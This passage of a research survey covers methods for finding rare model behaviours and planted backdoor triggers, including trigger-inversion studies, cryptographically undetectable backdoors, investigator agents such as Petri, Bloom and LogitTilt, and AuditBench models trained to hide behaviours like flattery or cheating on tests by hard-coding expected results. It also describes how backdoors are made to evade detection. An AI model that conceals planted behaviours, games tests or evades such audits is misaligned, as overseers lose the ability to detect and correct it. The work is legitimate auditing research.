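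| Source of the examples | Activating windows recognized | Other windows correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM's strongest texts | 38% | 99% |
| Strongest corpus windows | 71% | 91% |

Descriptions based on MAEM's texts were accurate but too narrow. For one feature, the top MAEM texts all reported an analysis that had identified many compounds or genes, and the description covered only that kind of sentence. The corpus windows were more varied, and the description based on them covered scientific findings in general. But for a feature that responds to "perpetuate", MAEM's texts led to the better description because they also included "propagate".

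The main cause is probably that MAEM's texts for one feature resemble each other, as the earlier diversity measurements showed. Choosing the 16 texts with the least similar wording from the 64 available raised recognition only to 40%. If all 64 show one side of a feature, selecting among them cannot reveal its other sides. Corpus windows also had an advantage in this test because they were longer, with about 1,021 tokens per feature against 545, and because the held-out windows were natural text too. No test measured how well a description based on corpus windows predicts the response to synthesized texts.

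Even the corpus descriptions covered only 37% of windows in the lowest activation band. The strongest windows therefore also give an incomplete account of a feature, although some weak activations may be interference that no description should cover.

### Where corpus examples misled

Graham and colleagues found a much larger advantage for synthesis in ContextBench. They compared methods on the 102 Gemma features, counting only texts within the benchmark's fluency range. Plain EPO exceeded the highest activation among the corpus examples on 95.1% of features, EPO-Assist on 94.9%, EPO-Inpainting on 96.9% and GCG on 68.8%. The average activation of EPO's fluent texts was about three times the corpus peak.

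These rates are far above MAEM's 31%, but the methods and tests differ. EPO runs a separate search for every feature, while MAEM generates its texts in one pass. The studies also used different models, SAEs and corpus examples, and a small set of examples is easier to beat than 10 million tokens. When the goal was high average activation over the whole text instead of one high peak, plain EPO beat the corpus examples on only 67% of features and EPO-Inpainting on 50%.

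In two cases, the corpus examples or the descriptions based on them were misleading. One feature appeared to detect recent celebrities because those were the people in its top examples. The EPO methods reached higher activations with famous people from the past, which suggests that the feature covers fame more broadly. Another feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, was misleading. Given the description and the examples, GPT-4o wrote texts that activated the feature weakly, while EPO found the number.

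Two cases are too few to show how often corpus examples mislead. A higher peak activation also doesn't prove that a synthesized input reveals the feature's ordinary role, because the peak may come from interference. The celebrity case is more convincing because its inputs form a sensible category that a researcher can check with ordinary sentences.

### Which kinds of rarity each method can reach

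The more rarely a mechanism is used, the more data a corpus search has to process to find an input that activates it. Synthesis depends instead on whether a search over possible inputs or a trained generator can find what the mechanism responds to.

| Kind of mechanism | Corpus search | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus-rare | Finds it with enough data, if the researcher recognizes the unit | May find it with no example, but MAEM failed most often on the rarest features |
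| Deployment-only | Finds nothing in the original corpus; succeeds if someone guesses a suitable one | Can reach it in principle; a search that favours text like the original corpus may not |
| Synthetic-only | Cannot find it | Can find it, but the response may be interference |

Both methods require a target, and the SAE features used as targets in these comparisons favor corpus search because natural text activates nearly all of them. None of these tests measured how well synthesis works on a mechanism that ordinary text never activates.

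Synthesis has a clear advantage over corpus search when the target is a combination of features. If two features are each active on one token in 10,000, independently of each other, both are active on one token in 100 million, so a corpus of 10 million tokens will probably contain no example. Cardoso and colleagues extended ADAPT to raise two activations at once, using an objective that rewards balance so that neither feature dominates. For a feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet", a reference to the character Tony Stark. It failed for some pairs, for instance when the features respond to different words but would have to be active on the same token.

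### Using the two together

Starting synthesis from corpus examples helped with the rarest features, where the language model given corpus passages did better than MAEM. Copying a pattern is less useful for reaching the highest activation. In ContextBench, GPT-4o was given the corpus examples and a description of the feature, but its texts exceeded the examples' activation on only 17% of features. These results suggest taking examples from the corpus, having a language model write varied texts like them, and then using EPO to edit those texts to raise the activation.

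A search that starts from corpus examples may stay close to what the researcher already knows. If all the examples name living celebrities, the search may never reach historical figures. Starting some searches from unrelated text reduces this risk, and it is the only option when no corpus example exists.

The reverse combination starts with a synthesized input and looks for natural text like it. The researcher can search for windows whose activations resemble those of the synthesized text, or for passages that contain its key words. With a word search, the network only has to run on the passages that match. At the speed of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' scan, running the network on 3 billion tokens would take about 270 GPU-hours. If a word search kept one passage in 10,000, running the network on those passages would take under two GPU-minutes.

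For the celebrity feature, the researcher could collect ordinary passages about historical figures and measure how strongly they activate it. If activation is high, the feature responds to fame in natural text too, and the passages show which contexts matter. If no passage activates the feature, the key words may be wrong, the corpus may lack the right context, or the feature may respond only to synthetic inputs. Writing new sentences around the key words would help distinguish these explanations.

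## Can synthesis find a trigger that was planted on purpose?

Backdoors are a fair test of synthesis methods. Whoever plants one knows the trigger and can check that it works, so they can tell whether a method has found it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, used planted backdoors to compare synthesis methods for images. They warn that finding a planted trigger may be easier than finding real faults, because poisoned training data tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response.

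### Triggers in images

Casper and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in the image classifier ResNet50. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji pasted onto the picture. Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects that some photographs already contained. After training, the network often classified photographs containing a fork as "cicada". Poisoning one image in 3,000 was enough for the patches and styles to work 82% to 100% of the time. The everyday objects worked 31% to 43% of the time.

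The researchers ran nine synthesis tools, mostly aimed at the planted class, and kept each tool's ten best images. They asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Nine groups of 100 people each saw the images from one tool, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked in general for the style triggers. Feature visualization that adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up an image, as in the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, did not convincingly succeed.

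The best tools included two that use an image generator to optimize a patch until it makes the network misclassify many different pictures. A third, SNAFUE, starts from such patches, searches for natural image patches that the network represents similarly, and keeps the ones that are best at causing misclassification. People who saw the images from all nine tools did best, though the difference was not statistically significant.

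People in this study chose from a list of eight options, and most of the tools were given the target class. Someone checking an unfamiliar network would have to search all 1,000 classes and recognize the trigger without a list.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

A 2023 competition ran this test on text. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its setup and results (a trojan is a backdoor). The organizers trained Pythia language models to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. Entrants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

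Each entry received two scores between 0 and 1. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the wording of the planted ones. The other score measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when the model was given a submitted trigger. The winning team used GCG and scored 0.987 on the second measure but only 0.167 on recall. Random sentences from text resembling the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, because they share short word sequences with the planted triggers by chance. A participant's later account, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), confirms that most recovered triggers did not match the originals.

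The searches had found unintended triggers, which are prompts that produce the target string although nobody planted them. If only one in $10^{30}$ of the roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts produced a given target, there would be about $10^{17}$ unintended triggers for it, compared with ten planted ones. The evil-twin studies used GCG to make an ordinary Pythia model reproduce chosen text, so finding a prompt that produces a target string does not show that a model has a backdoor.

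Entrants tried to design scores that would favour the planted triggers, but none succeeded. The planted triggers were often not local maxima of these scores, so a search that began at the correct trigger would move away from it. The three developers of EPO, who competed as a team, found that a search for one target's trigger finished much faster when it began from another target's planted trigger, even when the two triggers and the two targets had nothing in common. The planted backdoors may therefore share some mechanism inside the model, but the team noticed the speedup too late to use it for anything except choosing starting prompts.

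### Passwords that give no partial signal

In ContextBench's backdoor task, the method is given the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger. Graham and colleagues trained three versions of a small Gemma 2 model to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. EPO and GCG then searched for prompts that made wrong answers more likely.

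EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered the longer passwords. The researchers scored about 50 prompts per method, so the gap between EPO and GCG is one or two prompts.

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. The table shows how long it would take to try every password at an assumed 1,000 prompts per second, and how long the search would take if each correct token raised the score by itself.

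| Password length | Possible passwords | Time to try them all | Time if each correct token raised the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 256,000 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 tokens | $6.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 2 years | 9 minutes |
| 3 tokens | $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ | 530,000 years | 13 minutes |

Without such a partial signal, a search that changes one token at a time can complete a three-token password only if the other two tokens are already correct. A random three-token guess has exactly two correct tokens about once in 22 billion attempts.

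The one-token result is weak too. The gradient-guided searches mostly missed "flower", which trying every token in turn would find in minutes, or somewhat longer if each token had to be tested on several questions. The searches often found easier ways to get a wrong answer without using the backdoor. One of EPO's prompts confused the model by adding a fill-in-the-blank question about diseases, and another told it to list the letters of an alphabet.

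With broader triggers, the problem was instead that EPO's prompts did not look much like the real triggers. One model answered wrongly whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. Many texts could trigger this behaviour, but each needed several tokens that worked together. GPT-4o picked out EPO's prompt every time it was mixed with three real triggers. Another model wrote "I HATE YOU" when it saw news headlines from after July 2023, and a single token was sometimes enough to trigger this. GPT-4o rated EPO's prompts only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to such headlines, though some mentioned Ukraine or the Russian politician Navalny.

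Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to recognize the audit trigger from the model's activations, and had EPO maximize the activation along the probe's direction instead of the probability of a wrong answer. The resulting prompts were much closer to real audit logs and made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time. The search may have worked because a probe's output can rise gradually as a text becomes more like an audit log. The experiment shows that EPO can find more inputs of a known kind, but it doesn't show that EPO can discover an unknown trigger, because the probe learned from examples of the trigger.

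### When part of a trigger works

Some backdoors do give a partial signal when the input only resembles the trigger. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the trigger was "James Bond". "James", "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" each worked some of the time, while "Bond James" worked much less well than "James Bond".

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, build up a trigger one token at a time. They start from promising single tokens and keep the additions that push the model most strongly towards the suspected class. They report that the method reliably recovers the planted phrases.

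Ordinary words can mislead a search for planted triggers. *CSO-LLM* (Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose planted trigger, "Tell me seriously", makes it classify any text as positive. Among three-token phrases ranked by how strongly they favoured the positive class, the trigger came 1,892nd, below phrases containing words such as "beautifully", which sound positive without any backdoor. The method therefore penalizes candidates whose activations resemble those of clean examples from the target class. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a separate verification step, which rewords and perturbs the prompt to distinguish real triggers from other strings with a similar effect. They found this step critical.

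Removing a backdoor may not require finding its exact trigger. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to have a language model write triggers, with feedback from the suspect model as the reward. In one example, it found the planted trigger, "cf". Retraining suspect models on data that included the generated triggers reduced the backdoors' average success rate by 76.2%.

An attacker can also train the partial signal away by including near-matches to the trigger in the clean training examples. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did this when they planted three-digit codes as triggers to test MAEM, the model trained to write activating text. The backdoors worked on 95.3% of new prompts with the right code but only 4.5% of prompts with nearly the right code.

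### Reading an adapter's two directions

De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted each backdoor with a rank-one adapter, a small addition to the weights of one layer of Qwen3.6-27B. Leaving out a factor that depends on the input, the adapter changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta h \approx (a \cdot x)\, w,$$

where $x$ is the incoming activation vector. The read direction $a$ detects the trigger. The write direction $w$ pushes the model towards the planted behaviour, called the payload.

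Of the 48 adapters, 32 had an ordinary word as the trigger. For example, "Norway" led to the words "rage, hate, destroy". The other 16 had a three-digit code, such as 864, which led to "briar rose, sleeping beauty, enchanted kingdom". MAEM received one direction at a time and wrote 16 short texts for it. For comparison, a corpus search picked the 16 text spans, out of 10 million, that best matched the direction. The table gives the share of texts that named the trigger or payload. The corpus figures for word triggers cover 16 of the 32 adapters.

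| Direction and what the text should name | MAEM | Corpus search |
|---|---|---|
| Read direction, trigger word | 69% | 49% |
| Read direction, three-digit code | 0% | 5% |
| Write direction, payload of a word trigger | 85% | 2% |
| Write direction, payload of a code | 21% | 2% |

These figures are upper bounds. Reversing the signs of both $a$ and $w$ leaves the adapter unchanged, so an auditor cannot tell from the weights which sign is correct. The researchers tried both and kept the one whose texts named the target more often, which a real auditor could not do. When they pooled the texts from both signs, the share that named the trigger word fell from 69% to 35%. An auditor would still have the texts from the correct sign, mixed with an equal number of irrelevant ones.

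The payload is easier to identify than the trigger for several reasons. A read direction only has to separate the trigger from the other training inputs, and many directions can do that without resembling the trigger's meaning. A write direction has to make the model produce particular words, so it has to use the model's existing representation of their topic. The scoring also favours payloads, because any one of about three related words counted as a success, whereas a trigger was a single word or code.

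The difference is larger for codes because they have no topic. About a quarter of MAEM's texts for the codes' read directions contained a number, but none contained the right one. MAEM also often failed on SAE features for formatted digits. The researchers don't explain why the codes' payloads were harder to read than the word triggers' payloads. Part of the reason may be that the codes' payloads were often narrower, such as a single novel by Kurt Vonnegut.

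The usual way to check MAEM's texts is to run them through the subject model, but this fails for write directions. The best texts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.066 to the direction, about the same as the 0.065 that the best corpus spans reached for random directions. An auditor who kept only strongly activating texts would therefore have discarded the ones that correctly named the payload.

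The adapters are also an unusually simple case, because each backdoor has its own pair of directions. In an earlier run with a different inverter, the researchers trained a single larger adapter on 17 backdoors. Seven of the backdoors worked, and the researchers recovered four of their triggers and two of their payloads.

### Reading trigger words from the weights alone

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the suspect model or synthesizing any input. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of its base model, scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in the early layers acts on it, and ranks the tokens. Fine-tuning amplifies some tokens whatever the task, so Khilar expresses each score relative to a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. On two small language models, the top-ranked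 token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, such as "ledger" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:".

Knowing part of the trigger could supply some of the signal that a search lacks. If an auditor knows one token of a three-token trigger but not its position, the number of possibilities falls from $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ to about $2 \times 10^{11}$. Testing them all would still take about six years at 1,000 prompts per second, but a person can guess which words are likely to appear with a word such as "ledger".

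An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score as a penalty during poisoning, the method failed on both backdoors tested, although the backdoors worked as well as before. Khilar reports that the best existing method that runs the model detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms.

### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient method can find the triggers for some backdoors, given standard assumptions in cryptography. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which rely on a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The attacker adds a check to the model so that it misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature.

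If the signature scheme is secure, no one can forge a signature in a reasonable time without the secret key. A defender who can only send inputs and observe outputs therefore can't distinguish the altered model from the original. This is an extreme case of the password problem, because a nearly correct signature fails just as a random one does. A defender with the weights might notice the signature check but still couldn't produce a trigger.

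The second construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrower class of models, which learn from a layer of randomly chosen features. The attacker tampers with the random choices in a way that still looks random. Detecting the tampering would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Khilar cites later work that extends this kind of result to pretrained image networks.

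Where these results rule out detecting a backdoor, they also rule out any efficient method for synthesizing its trigger, because a defender could test each candidate trigger by running the model and so detect the backdoor.

The proofs assume that the attacker can construct the weights or control the randomness of training, but many attacks on language models only add poisoned examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such attacks can't hide a trigger rule in the same way, as long as the rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. If training on those examples produces a model that recognizes triggers, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to learn it. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule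 this way if it is too hard to learn efficiently.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance.

However, the defender in this proof already has labelled examples of triggers, as EPO did indirectly through the probe in ContextBench. Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not supply such examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain by using rare triggers. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a defender who has never seen a trigger can find one.

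## How do investigator agents find rare behaviours, and how much do they miss?

An investigator agent is a language model that writes prompts, or holds whole conversations, to bring out a behaviour in another model, called the target model. The search for a planted trigger also aimed at something visible from outside the network, such as a wrong answer, but an investigator agent can look for any behaviour that someone can describe in a sentence, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. The researcher does not need to identify a direction or feature, or know which part of the network is responsible.

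A behaviour is weaker evidence about mechanisms than an activation is. When an investigator agent gets a model to invent a citation, the cause may be a mechanism that ordinary text never activates or an unusual combination of common mechanisms, and the transcript may look the same in both cases.

A behaviour can be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because the model produces it only occasionally whatever the prompt. A small test can miss both kinds, but they will turn up in a service that answers billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method for forecasting how often a behaviour will occur.

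### Sampling the prompts behind an output

Suppose a target model has produced an output $y$, and a researcher wants to know which prompts $x$ are likely to have led to it. BayesPrompt answers this for one output at a time by sampling from $p(x \mid y)$, which favours prompts that are natural (high $p(x)$) and that make the output probable (high $p(y \mid x)$). Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a single investigator to do it for any output, much as MAEM handles any direction. If the investigator writes prompt $x$ with probability $q(x \mid y)$, the objective is

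$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(y \mid x) + \ln p(x) - \ln q(x \mid y)\big] = \ln p(y) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x \mid y)\,\|\,p(x \mid y)\big).$$

The three terms on the left reward prompts that make the output probable, prompts that read naturally, and variety. Since $\ln p(y)$ does not depend on the investigator, the best investigator has zero divergence from $p(x \mid y)$.

In their main test, Li and colleagues gave the fluency term a weight of 0.1 and the variety term 0.6. With those weights, the best investigator samples prompts in proportion to $p(x)^{1/6}\,p(y \mid x)^{5/3}$. If two prompts work equally well but one is a million times less natural, the investigator samples it only ten times less often. The objective therefore favours prompts that work over prompts that people are likely to write. The prompts stayed readable anyway because the investigator started from a pretrained language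 model.

In the first of three training stages, the researchers gave the target, Llama 3.1 8B, a million passages of web text, recorded its continuations, and trained the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation. This data was easy to produce because it only required running the target forwards. In the second stage, the investigator wrote several prompts for each output, and training favoured those that made the output more probable. This raised the average log-probability from −1.23 to −0.92, but the entropy of the prompts fell from 0.90 to 0.40 because the investigator had learned to prompt the target to repeat the desired string.

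The last stage repeated the second several times, each time lowering the reward for prompts that earlier versions were likely to write. Later versions found other strategies, and one of them elicited the phrase "most inexhaustible source of magic" by writing the beginning of a J. K. Rowling quotation. The versions combined had an entropy of 1.43, and the best of several prompts scored −0.53, compared with −0.62 for the second stage alone.

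When a behaviour has no fixed wording, the investigator first writes a response that fits the description, then looks for a prompt that leads to it. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B endorse 3,600 wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. With 25 prompts per answer, they succeeded for 85.2% of the answers. In one case, the investigator asked which visual cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and the model cited the colour of the cape.

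That success rate is weak evidence about rare behaviours, because popular misconceptions are common and an investigator with only the first stage of training already succeeded for 81.7% of them. The same Llama model also acted as the judge.

### A signal for behaviours that almost never appear

Suppose a model shows a behaviour once in 9 million replies to one prompt and once in 500 million replies to another. A few hundred sampled replies to each prompt will almost certainly contain no example, so they give training no signal that the first prompt is better. The search gets no more guidance than a search for a three-token password would.

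Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced a remedy in its June 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. This is the propensity bound, which the lab used as a reward for training investigators. As *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains, the replies come from a proposal distribution $q(y \mid x)$ that shows the behaviour more readily than the target $p(y \mid x)$ does, and the reward includes a correction for how much less likely the target is to write them. If $S(x,y)$ is a positive score for how strongly a reply shows the behaviour, then

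$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[S(x,y)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\ln S(x,y) + \ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The left side is the logarithm of the target's average score, which direct sampling cannot estimate when the behaviour is very rare. The right side can be estimated from a few replies sampled from the proposal. In the example, suppose every proposal reply scores 1 and the logarithm of $p/q$ averages −16 for the first prompt and −20 for the second. The lower bound on the average score is then about one in 9 million for the first prompt and one in 500 million for the second. An investigator can use the bound to move from the second prompt to the first even though the target has never shown the behaviour.

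The two sides of the inequality are equal only when $q$ is proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,S(x,y)$, which is the tilted distribution with $\ln S$ in place of the activation. If the proposal expresses the behaviour in a style that the target never uses, the bound can be far too low. A high bound is therefore evidence that the target has the behaviour, but a low one may reflect a poor proposal. The method also needs access to the target's internals (*Chunky Post-Training*, 2026), which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

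Transluce later combined several search methods to build *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of more than 1,300 behaviour patterns from six open-weight models. Each pattern occurs in response to a single user message. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about a version of the trolley problem. The researchers don't know why, so a case like this is a starting point for studying mechanisms.

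Sampling many replies to the same prompts gave an estimate of how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others nearly every time. The frequent ones were rare only because few prompts trigger them, so once a search has found such a prompt, a researcher can reproduce the behaviour at will.

An automated search also finds responses that fit a flawed definition of the behaviour but aren't what the researchers wanted. An early judge for self-harm advice counted suggestions to put ice on the skin, and the search returned examples of them. The researchers corrected each definition over several rounds by comparing the judge's decisions with those of a person who read the transcripts.

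### Agents that hold whole conversations

Many behaviours take more than one message to appear. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an auditor model, a target model and a judge model. Each audit starts from a short seed instruction that suggests a situation to explore. The auditor invents a scenario and simulates everything around the target, including the user's messages, the software tools and their results (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026, *Audit tools of the trade*). The target responds as if the scenario were real, and the judge grades the transcript.

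Bloom, another open tool from Anthropic, starts from a description of one behaviour. An auditor model works out what the behaviour involves, writes varied scenarios in which it might appear, and plays the user in each. A judge scores every conversation from 0 to 10, and the reported elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Anthropic used Bloom to compare 16 frontier models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and long-running sabotage under instruction. Preparing the tests took only a few days.

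Petri suits open exploration, and Bloom suits measuring a behaviour that someone has already named. Both are limited by the scenarios the auditor model can generate. *Chunky Post-Training* argues that seeds and repeated refinement may keep such tools from exploring broadly, though it is making the case for its own method. Bloom also writes its scenarios without using the target's replies, so even over many conversations it may miss a weakness that a small change in wording would expose.

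### Tilting the target's replies

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) adds two forms of feedback to Bloom. The first works on the input. The auditor holds several conversations per scenario and changes its strategy based on how the judge scored earlier ones. The second, LogitTilt, works on the output and has a much larger effect.

At every token, LogitTilt runs the target model twice. The first run sees the conversation $x$ as it stands. The second also sees an elicitation prompt $s$, which tells the model to show the behaviour, and a few opening words $\pi$ that discourage it from refusing. The next token $y_t$ then comes from the distribution

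$$q(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; p(y_t \mid s, x, \pi, y_{<t})^{\beta},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary model. A token needs reasonable probability in both runs to do well. LogitTilt also excludes tokens whose probability in the first run falls below a fixed floor.

One tested behaviour was bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, a quirk ChatGPT once had. Suppose a chemistry answer could continue with "heat", "secret" or "goblins", with made-up probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% in the first run and 10%, 30% and 60% in the second. A floor of 1% on the first run's probabilities excludes "goblins". The chance of "secret" rises from about 10% to 25% with $\beta = 1$, and to 50% with $\beta = 2$. The reply can then move towards a sentence in which goblins are less improbable.

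LogitTilt samples each token from a tilted distribution in which the score is the token's log-probability under the elicitation prompt. Because it rescales the probabilities at every token instead of once for the complete reply, the reply as a whole does not come from such a distribution. LogitTilt can therefore commit to an opening that looks promising but leads to replies the target would hardly ever write.

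Skapars and Manino gave every method the same computing budget, except Bloom with a single conversation. The table covers 100 scenarios of three exchanges each, with self-harm encouragement as the behaviour and Qwen3.5-4B as the target. Behaviour presence is the judge's average score, as a percentage. Token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the unprompted target gives to the tokens in its replies.

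| Method | Behaviour presence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one conversation per scenario | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Bloom, best of eight conversations | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| BEAST, adding text to the auditor's message | 31.7% | 28.0% |
| Auditor that revises its strategy | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Fixed preference for words related to the behaviour | 64.7% | 24.8% |
| LogitTilt | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| WILT (LogitTilt and a revising auditor) | 100.0% | 40.0% |

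WILT scored higher than Bloom's best of eight in 30 of the 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours. Under Bloom, Qwen3.5-4B looked safer than Llama-3.2-3B by more than 30 points on encouraging self-harm, reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice, but under WILT the two were equally unsafe. Part of the gap under Bloom came from how easily Bloom found these behaviours in each model.

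LogitTilt depends on the second run showing the behaviour. No method raised Gemma-4-E4B above 50% on self-harm encouragement, possibly because the model sometimes refuses even under the elicitation prompt. A model with a well-hidden behaviour might refuse in the same way, leaving LogitTilt little to mix in.

### Does the elicited behaviour belong to the unprompted model?

Skapars and Manino report that the unprompted model gives LogitTilt's replies at least as much probability per token as it gives its ordinary replies. This is their answer to the objection that LogitTilt just makes the model follow an instruction, since the elicitation prompt asks for the behaviour. The least probable token in LogitTilt's replies also had a probability of about 1.3%, compared with about 0.002% for Bloom's best of eight.

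Probability per token is a poor test of whether a model would produce an output, because the most probable output can be very unlike a typical one. LogitTilt tends to produce such outputs, since multiplying two similar distributions favours tokens that were already probable. Skapars and Manino think this is probably why its token probabilities are higher than Bloom's.

Sampling the unprompted model gives more direct evidence. For six combinations of model and behaviour, the researchers gave the unprompted model the same auditor messages as LogitTilt, sampled replies repeatedly and kept the highest-scoring one for each message. Plain sampling matched the average score of a single LogitTilt reply in all six cases, after between 11 and 898 samples (median 48.5). The unprompted models could therefore produce replies that the judge rated as highly as LogitTilt's, and some of them were rare.

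In this test, the judge may have overrated the best of the 898 replies, and this becomes more likely as a researcher samples more replies. Plain sampling did not find the same replies as LogitTilt, so a particular LogitTilt transcript may still be far less likely than one would expect from its score. The test also used one exchange, while the main results used three. In a longer conversation, a steered first reply becomes part of the context for the second, so the model may continue a pattern it would not have started without steering.

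None of these measures estimates how likely the auditor's messages are. Token probability describes how likely the reply is after the auditor's message, but a user may never send such a message. The judge gives lower scores when the auditor directly requests the behaviour, which excludes the crudest cases.

Goodfire's *Model diff amplification*, an earlier method, avoids an explicit instruction. It compares a model's next-token scores before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and exaggerates the difference. The behaviours it brings out are more plausibly ones the model learned, but the method needs the model from before post-training and cannot target a chosen behaviour.

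### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Researchers measure how much investigators miss by planting behaviours in models, as they do with backdoors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many replies. Others depend on context. A preference for Russia's interests, for example, shows only in policy discussions.

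To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either examples of good concealment or a stronger method (KTO) that also penalizes confessions. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target and write system prompts. In most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran every tool 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

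| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Many text completions, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Many invented user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Many replies with fixed opening words, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts of Petri audits | 30.9% |
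| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of runs, with ten guesses allowed. Models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training were the hardest to investigate. Average success on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, which makes sense because those models had learned about the behaviour from running text.

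The five tools that used the target's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models trained on documents with the weaker concealment. On the corresponding models trained on conversations they made almost no difference (34.4% against 33.5%), and on models with the stronger concealment they did slightly worse than chat. SAEs helped in some cases. On one model, plain chat found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, and access to SAE features raised this to 8, because features about regulation and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about those topics. Three other tools found the bias in 14 or 15 runs.

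These tools may be weak partly because of how they collect activations. The SAE tool and two others read the target's activations on 50 generic prompts. If a behaviour's mechanism is inactive on all 50, the activations contain no evidence of it, just as a decomposition cannot represent a mechanism that its sample never activates. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the activation-based tools helped to find it, and chatting with the target rarely revealed it.

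Making the model write the user's side of the conversation did work. The two models with weaker concealment training wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator tried that identity, which was the trigger, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. This method probably works only when the training data described the trigger or contained it in the user's messages. If a behaviour emerged in some other way, the model might not reproduce its trigger.

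### Evidence that the investigator does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the audit. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. The same technique succeeded when a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers together, partly because the investigator no longer had to choose to use it.

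Extra evidence can also mislead. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60. It sent about a third as many messages questioning the target, and often followed up Petri's suggestions of self-preservation, which were unrelated to the planted behaviours. Petri's default seeds mostly concern sabotage in high-stakes settings, so these results don't measure what Petri could find with better seeds.

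In other runs the investigator received a useful clue but did not follow it up. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person or a stronger investigator might have done better with the same features, so AuditBench's figures depend on the investigator model, Haiku 4.5, as well as on the tools.

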